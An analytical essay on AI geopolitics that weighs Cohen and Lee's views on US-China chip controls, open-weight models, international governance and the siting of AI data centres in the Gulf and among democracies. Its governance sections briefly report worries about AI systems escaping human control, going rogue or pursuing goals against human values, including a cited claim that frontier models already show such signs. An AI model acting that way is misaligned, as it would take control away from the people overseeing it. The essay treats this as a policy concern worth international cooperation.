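Cohen and Lee wrote that censorship often left Chinese developers with smaller and more restricted training sets. This handicap was the weakest of the three. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, about as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The firewall stops ordinary users from reading foreign websites, but a large company can still collect text from those sites. Chinese developers have also learned from American models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

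Censorship affects Chinese models' answers more than their capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models. The effect is partly reversible because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

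The argument about strict rules was more plausible. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might say, so a government that insists on controlling speech creates a difficult engineering problem for developers. China's draft rules of April 2023 required generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values". Cohen and Lee thought such rules, together with Beijing's crackdown on technology companies since 2020, would deter entrepreneurs.

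The final rules, which took effect that August, were looser. They exempted research and any product not offered to the Chinese public, so developers could experiment before having to censor their products. Two of DeepSeek's rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Segal counts the party's firm control over companies as a Chinese advantage because it keeps their relations stable. He contrasts this stability with the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

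Still, some founders do leave. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, Beijing opened a review of the deal.

### A lead of about six months

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers. Cohen wrote in 2026 that these models spread quickly and cheaply and appeal to the Global South, while American companies lead in closed models and in sales. He argued that there were several AI races, not one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees and attributes China's choices to industry constraints and government policy. China's chip shortage may have encouraged open release,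 since a company that gives its model away does not need the chips to run it for every foreign customer.

Cohen expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen again as American labs moved to Blackwell chips and larger training runs, but there is little sign of this so far. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, who had been President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In office, Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible". If the controls delayed China without stopping it, one would expect a fairly steady lag like this, though nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them.

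### The inter-AI years and the risks of AI

Sullivan also cautioned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. Cohen and Lee had considered how governments might manage both aims during the "inter-AI years", their term for a short window in which to shape the technology. The window opened in November 2022, when ChatGPT's release gave leaders everywhere access to generative AI at the same time. Cohen and Lee expected countries to have formed blocs by the time it closed.

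Four years after ChatGPT, policy is less settled than they expected. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and a Biden rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying chips lasted only four months. Two blocs have begun to form, but Kazakhstan joined both.

Cohen and Lee discussed three kinds of risk. Misuse includes misinformation, cyberattacks and instructions for making weapons. Unpredictability and bias arise because even developers cannot fully explain a model's behaviour, which may lead to unfair decisions in policing, health care or hiring. Existential risk is the possibility that AI rapidly becomes far more capable while pursuing aims that conflict with human values. They attributed this worry to "many investors and experts" and did not say whether they shared it.

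Cohen has spoken more dramatically elsewhere. The consultancy Metis Strategy quotes him calling generative AI the greatest thing people have built that "they don't fully understand" and the greatest "experiment in anarchy". But he and Schmidt opened *The New Digital Age* with almost the same words about the internet, so the remark is poor evidence of his views on losing control of AI.

They do not address existential risk, and this omission matters for the rest of the argument. Each group of countries can write its own rules if the worst dangers are misinformation and biased hiring. But if an AI system could escape human control, a careless developer in any country could endanger everyone, so rules that left out China would be badly incomplete.

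### Against a pause and a nuclear-style treaty

Cohen and Lee thought that comprehensive global governance was probably unrealistic, at least in the short term. Too many companies and governments were involved, the technology spread too easily, and the incentives to outcompete rivals were too strong. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had signed recommendations on AI ethics in 2021, but these were not binding and the signatories still differed on important points. In March 2023, thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Cohen and Lee dismissed this idea for the same reasons. Any developer that paused would have lost ground to those that continued.

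They also rejected nuclear arms control as a model for AI. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI and sell it cheaply to almost anyone. They did not think nuclear agreements had worked especially well, either. The world had three nuclear powers when the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 and now has nine, with about 12,500 warheads.

That history can support the opposite conclusion. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

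The point about companies is stronger, but it depends on how expensive the best AI is to build. Cohen and Lee described two possible futures. If models kept growing, only a few companies could afford them, and their huge data centres would give regulators "clear chokepoints". If smaller models proved good enough, power would be less concentrated, but many more people could misuse them. Both have partly happened. A few companies train the strongest models in enormous data centres, and capable open models follow some months later. An agreement limited to the largest training runs therefore looks more feasible than comprehensive governance. It would have to include China, though, because otherwise Chinese companies could soon release open models with the capabilities the others had agreed to restrict.

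### A club of democracies and a scientific panel

Instead, Cohen and Lee wanted narrower agreements among like-minded countries. They thought the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched in 2023 to agree on principles for advanced AI, was the most significant effort under way. They also revived the proposal for a T-12. Their precedent was the Clean Network, an American campaign to keep Chinese equipment out of 5G networks.

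Cohen and Fontaine's original list for the T-12 was the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea, India, Israel, Finland and Sweden. It left out Taiwan and the Netherlands, and without them the group would find it hard to enforce any policy on advanced chips.

Nobody has created a T-12. Pax Silica comes closest, but the United States has recruited its members for what they add to supply chains, and they include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers work together to keep their choice between American and Chinese AI. This proposal suits Cohen's swing states better than the T-12, whose members would side with the United States.

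Cohen and Lee's other suggestion has fared better. They backed a proposal for an expert panel, modelled on the one for climate change, to assess AI's progress and risks regularly and impartially. In Goldman Sachs' *Uncharted territory* (2023), a podcast recorded the day their paper came out, Cohen praised climate diplomacy for giving governments "a shared set of facts" and warned against taking this for granted.

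Two such bodies now exist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which has an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries, including China. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts. The United States, whose companies lead the field, voted against it.

### Can rivals cooperate on loss of control?

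Cohen and Lee looked for cooperation among friendly countries and did not consider whether the United States and China might work together on a single danger that threatened both. Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, argues that they should, while still competing over the technology. She ran the chip controls as Biden's commerce secretary, so she is hard to dismiss as naive about China. Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, reports a similar view from the economist Jason Furman, who thinks that being first will matter only in some areas but that AI going rogue would be a shared problem. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

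This kind of cooperation does not need much goodwill. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI system has a selfish reason to want its rival's labs to be safe. In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by making that promise, but a limit on training would require both countries to give up a great deal, and each would need proof that the other was complying.

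Some people in Beijing evidently take the danger seriously. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and China has an interest in slowing the AI race because it is behind. But Chinese officials who want talks can now cite the party's own journal.

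Washington's main step in 2026 was an agreement with companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The accord shows that fierce competitors can accept the same checks when a government presses them together. No government can press both American and Chinese companies this way, so the accord is only modest evidence that the two countries could agree.

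Britain wants to bring both powers into one agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which the United States and China both belong, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Whether Cohen and Lee were too pessimistic will probably depend on the checks. Both powers could easily promise to keep humans in control, but neither could rely on the other's promise without some way to inspect its largest data centres.

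## Where AI data centres are built, and who decides

Cohen thinks the United States cannot build enough of the largest data centres at home, which gives him a more immediate reason than inspections to care where they are built. He argued this in "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics", an October 2024 article for Foreign Policy, and on Goldman Sachs' podcast the following month.

Governments can use permits, power supplies and export licences to influence where companies build data centres, whereas geology determines where a country can drill for oil. In CNBC's *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'*, Cohen said that "nations, not nature" would decide where data centres are built. He calls the deliberate use of this influence "data center diplomacy". In a summary for Goldman's clients, which the financial site ZeroHedge reproduced in *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes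 Next Debate*, he described how Washington would look for able, willing and trusted partners, pool public and private capital, and deal with security and privacy risks.

### A shortage of space and power

On the podcast, Cohen said the urgent question about AI was whether builders could keep pace with demand. He thought they could, "but not exclusively in the US". He found other questions interesting but not urgent: whether open or closed models would win, whether the uses of AI would ever justify the spending, and which companies would come out ahead.

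These questions are harder to separate than he suggested, because the country needs the extra data centres only if people will pay for their output. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue added about 8.5 per cent to the data centre's lifetime value, while building it in the United Arab Emirates instead of the United States added only 3.5 per cent.

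Cohen put the number of data centres worldwide at about 8,000, with roughly 3,000 in the United States. Less than 3 per cent of the space in the American centres was vacant, so AI companies could not simply rent more. Most older data centres run cloud services, which spread modest amounts of power across many racks of servers. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can draw about 120 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical older rack, and it needs liquid cooling. Cohen said that converting the older sites would be too expensive, impractical or impossible.

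Cohen estimated that the United States needed more than 35 gigawatts of new power for AI, about as much as 35 typical nuclear plants produce. Most of it had to be baseload power, which is available around the clock, so he ruled out solar and wind. The country had plenty of natural gas for the short term and could add nuclear plants later. But he expected local opposition, slow permits and an ageing grid to make it harder to get that power to the new sites.

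Cohen was too quick to dismiss solar and wind, since batteries and gas generators can cover the hours when they produce little. This costs more, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that electricity usually comes to less than 10 per cent of an American AI data centre's annual revenue, so operators can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. The number of buildings is also a poor measure of AI capacity, because it counts a small server room and a gigawatt campus the same. The United States had three-eighths of the buildings but about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters.

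### Three places for the overflow

Cohen said the United States needed an "overflow option" and described three, none of which he thought was great.

| Where to build | What attracted Cohen | What worried him |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic partners such as Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia and France | They would stay on America's side | Domestic disputes over power, and a poor record of building quickly on a large scale |
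| Countries with cheap baseload power, such as Malaysia and Indonesia | Low energy costs | They would probably let China use the capacity |
| Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar | Cheap energy, land, capital, fast construction and coastal sites that help with cooling | They might not be on America's side in ten years |

Cohen guessed that Washington would support building data centres in both democracies and the Gulf, and that Trump would favour the Gulf. He also expected the administration to offer Saudi Arabia chips as part of a deal in which it would recognise Israel. In 2025, Saudi Arabia got permission to buy the chips without recognising Israel.

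His concern about Southeast Asia was well founded. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. American rules restricted sales of the chips to China but generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries.

Cohen's summary for clients also named Japan and South Korea as partners, mainly for their technology industries. But a country with a strong chip industry isn't necessarily a good place to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 40 months in South Korea, compared with 24 in the United States.

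### Why the Emirates faced a "binary choice"

The UAE has most of what American AI companies lack. Its sovereign funds can pay for whole data centres, it has land and cheap energy, and its officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect AI projects first. But it needs advanced chips, and since 2023 the US government has required a licence to export them there.

Washington used those licences to make the country choose between the United States and China. American officials feared that technology would leak to China through G42, the leading Emirati AI company, which had used Huawei equipment. G42 agreed to remove the equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Cohen concluded on the podcast that, for AI that needs the most advanced chips, the Gulf states faced a "binary choice" between the two powers in the short and medium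 term, and all three were choosing the United States.

This limits the swing-state idea considerably. A country can bargain with two rival powers only if it can do business with either, and China had few chips to sell. In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Huawei was offering customers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of its older AI chips. The UAE could still sell oil to China while buying chips from America. It could negotiate with Washington over how many chips it got and on what conditions, but it could not credibly threaten to buy them from China instead.

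Cohen said much the same in April 2026 at Hudson Institute's *The Future of the Gulf* (2026), where he called technology "the one exception" to the Gulf states' freedom to deal with both powers. The next month, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, went further, saying that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (quoted in Soliman, 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*).

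The choice will stay binary as long as China cannot export good chips in quantity. Operators replace AI chips every three to six years, so a Gulf government that wanted to change sides would need a Chinese supplier ready at the next replacement. Cohen worries about where these countries will stand in ten years, and the answer therefore depends largely on whether American chips are still far ahead by then.

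### What was built by May 2026

Cohen said in November 2024 that the United States had 12 to 18 months to make "a very important decision" about where to build AI data centres. When that period ended in May 2026, no single decision had settled the question. Companies had built mostly in the United States, while two administrations had changed the rules for other countries.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most limits but capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries, including the Gulf states, could import. Cohen told the Hudson audience that Gulf leaders found this disheartening because they had already cut ties with Chinese suppliers at America's request. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply.

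Trump was touring the Gulf that week. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-owned AI company, and the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project involving OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle.

Export approvals came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts Nvidia's planned supply to Humain at up to 600,000 chips, so Humain's authorisation covered about 6 per cent of that. Microsoft, which had moved faster, said that month that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 design, to the UAE and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

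OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was already far larger. Its first phase took 13 months to power up, and by December 2025 it was running about 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. When Cohen's article came out, Goldman expected four of those companies to spend about $600 billion over three years.

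Cohen was right about the grid but underestimated how much companies could build without waiting for it. Many American builders generated their own power on site, mostly from gas, which can save a year or more. xAI, for example, installed about 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. But on-site power costs more, pollutes, and is hard to scale to several gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

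The shortage he described persists. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that some American counties have suspended new data centres and that some states may follow. New power plants are also slow to join the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024 American projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 months to start operating. Waits are even longer in some allied countries. In the United Kingdom, providers have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid, although the government has begun reforms.

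### China builds at home

Cohen overstated China's part in the race to build abroad. On the podcast he described "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a domestic programme, as a $6.1 billion Chinese effort to create data centre hubs "around the world". Beijing launched the programme in 2022 to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper. CNBC called it a national initiative.

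The mistake matters because China has too few advanced chips but plenty of electricity, which is nearly the reverse of America's problem. Cohen himself wrote in February 2026 that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. Chinese companies run data centres abroad, including Alibaba's in Dubai and Huawei's in Riyadh, but they go abroad to reach customers or rent restricted chips, and have little need for foreign electricity.

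### Drones and cables

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and in early March Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. CSIS reports that the strikes disrupted banking and payments, and that Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it considered military targets.

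In 2024 Cohen worried that the Gulf states might drift away from the United States, but Iran's attacks showed that close ties with it could also be dangerous. CSIS notes that the UAE had sided most closely with Washington and Israel, and that Iran hit it harder than its more cautious neighbours. CSIS also says that Amazon's systems in the Gulf were processing targeting data for American forces while serving local banks, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments before the strikes on Iran began.

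The war has damaged some data centres but has not stopped the Gulf's plans. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told CNN that he felt "as bullish as I ever have" about long-term investment in the region. But Amazon already has a lot of money in the Gulf, and both Amazon and Microsoft declined to tell CNN whether the war had changed their plans. Soliman found that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

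Soliman thinks the data centres can be defended. By his figures, the Gulf states stopped about 95 per cent of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched through 6 May. The other 253 got through, and Amazon's customers lost services after only a few hits. According to one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model, a short war that delays construction by six months leaves a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7 per cent less than one in the United States, and a longer war with a one-year delay leaves it worth 7.8 per cent less.

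Gulf data centres also depend on subsea cables, which carry about 95 per cent of international data. Cohen wrote about these cables in "The AI Economy's Massive Vulnerability", a 2025 article for Foreign Policy. In Bloomberg's *Goldman's Jared Cohen and George Lee on the Unprecedented Shocks in Geopolitics* (2025), he said that about 150 cables break each year and that 14 cables in the Red Sea carry 90 per cent of the traffic between Europe and Asia. When Houthi missiles sank a cargo ship there in 2024, its anchor cut some of these cables.

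A few months earlier, his summary for clients had listed the region's cables as one reason to build in the Gulf. The cables are both an attraction and a risk, and which matters more depends on what a data centre is used for. A company can train a model almost anywhere, but it needs fast, dependable connections to serve users. Soliman sees the Gulf's closeness to South Asia and East Africa as one of its main advantages, but that advantage is worth much less if the cables keep breaking.

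### The case for building among democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should build data centres mainly with other democracies. In their model, which adds up costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years, the time it takes to get a data centre running matters more than any other cost or policy they tested. A one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million. They estimate that, once approved, a project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

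These results support much of what Cohen said. Leaving aside the effects of the war, the UAE is the fastest and most profitable of the ten countries, and several democracies are very slow. But the differences in profit are small, with Finland, Canada and India all within about 5.5 per cent of the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments can cut delays by speeding up permits and reforming the queue for grid connections, whereas Cohen treated slow construction as a lasting weakness of democracies.

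They prefer democracies because a host government can tax a data centre, regulate its operators and, in a crisis, cut off access. They compare the power of a group of hosts to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would make a catastrophic AI accident more likely. This argument applies better to China than to the Gulf, where American companies would develop many of the models.

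The model probably makes the democracies look faster than they are. Its timelines leave out early planning and land permits, when local objectors can hold up a project for years. It also covers a data centre too small to train the most advanced AI models, while Cohen's doubts were about building on a very large scale. The record so far supports him. In June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea still had no major AI cluster publicly known to be running. The European Union had received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" a year earlier but had still not started building any.

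Still, if the UAE's advantage was only 3.5 per cent before the war, the United States would give up little by choosing a safer partner that could build almost as fast. Finland and Canada look like the best candidates, if their grids can handle the load.

### What Goldman Sachs stands to gain

Cohen's employer, Goldman Sachs, makes money from the construction he describes. In February 2026 it led a $25 billion bond sale for Oracle, which was adding data centre capacity for OpenAI and other customers. Goldman also manages money for Gulf investors. In 2024 it agreed a $1 billion partnership with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, to lend to companies in Asia.

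The Global Institute is part of this business. Cohen said on the Bloomberg podcast that governments bring the institute their ambitions in areas such as AI, and that it helps define them and then "make it happen" through Goldman Sachs's investment banking and asset management arms. The institute's web page, *Global Institute*, offers "analysis and commercial opportunities". *The New Wealth of Nations* (Cohen and Lee, 2025), by the institute's two heads, describes the rise of "instrumental capital", state-directed money that seeks both profit and power. The institute serves clients like the sovereign funds that invest this money.

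The Goldman Sachs Global Institute also paid for some of the publicity. In April 2025 Cohen discussed the growing role of swing states in AI on FP Live, Foreign Policy's interview programme. According to the notes to that episode, *The Geopolitics of AI*, the institute sponsored the series. It also sponsored an episode that December, *The New (Sovereign) Wealth of Nations* (2025), in which Cohen talked about Gulf sovereign funds.

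Goldman's financial interest is a weak reason to doubt Cohen's comparison of sites. The bank can earn fees on a data centre in Texas as easily as on one in Abu Dhabi, and Cohen warned that the Gulf states might not stay on America's side. Its interest is a better reason to question his priorities, because a bank that finances construction benefits when clients treat building as urgent and put off questions about demand.
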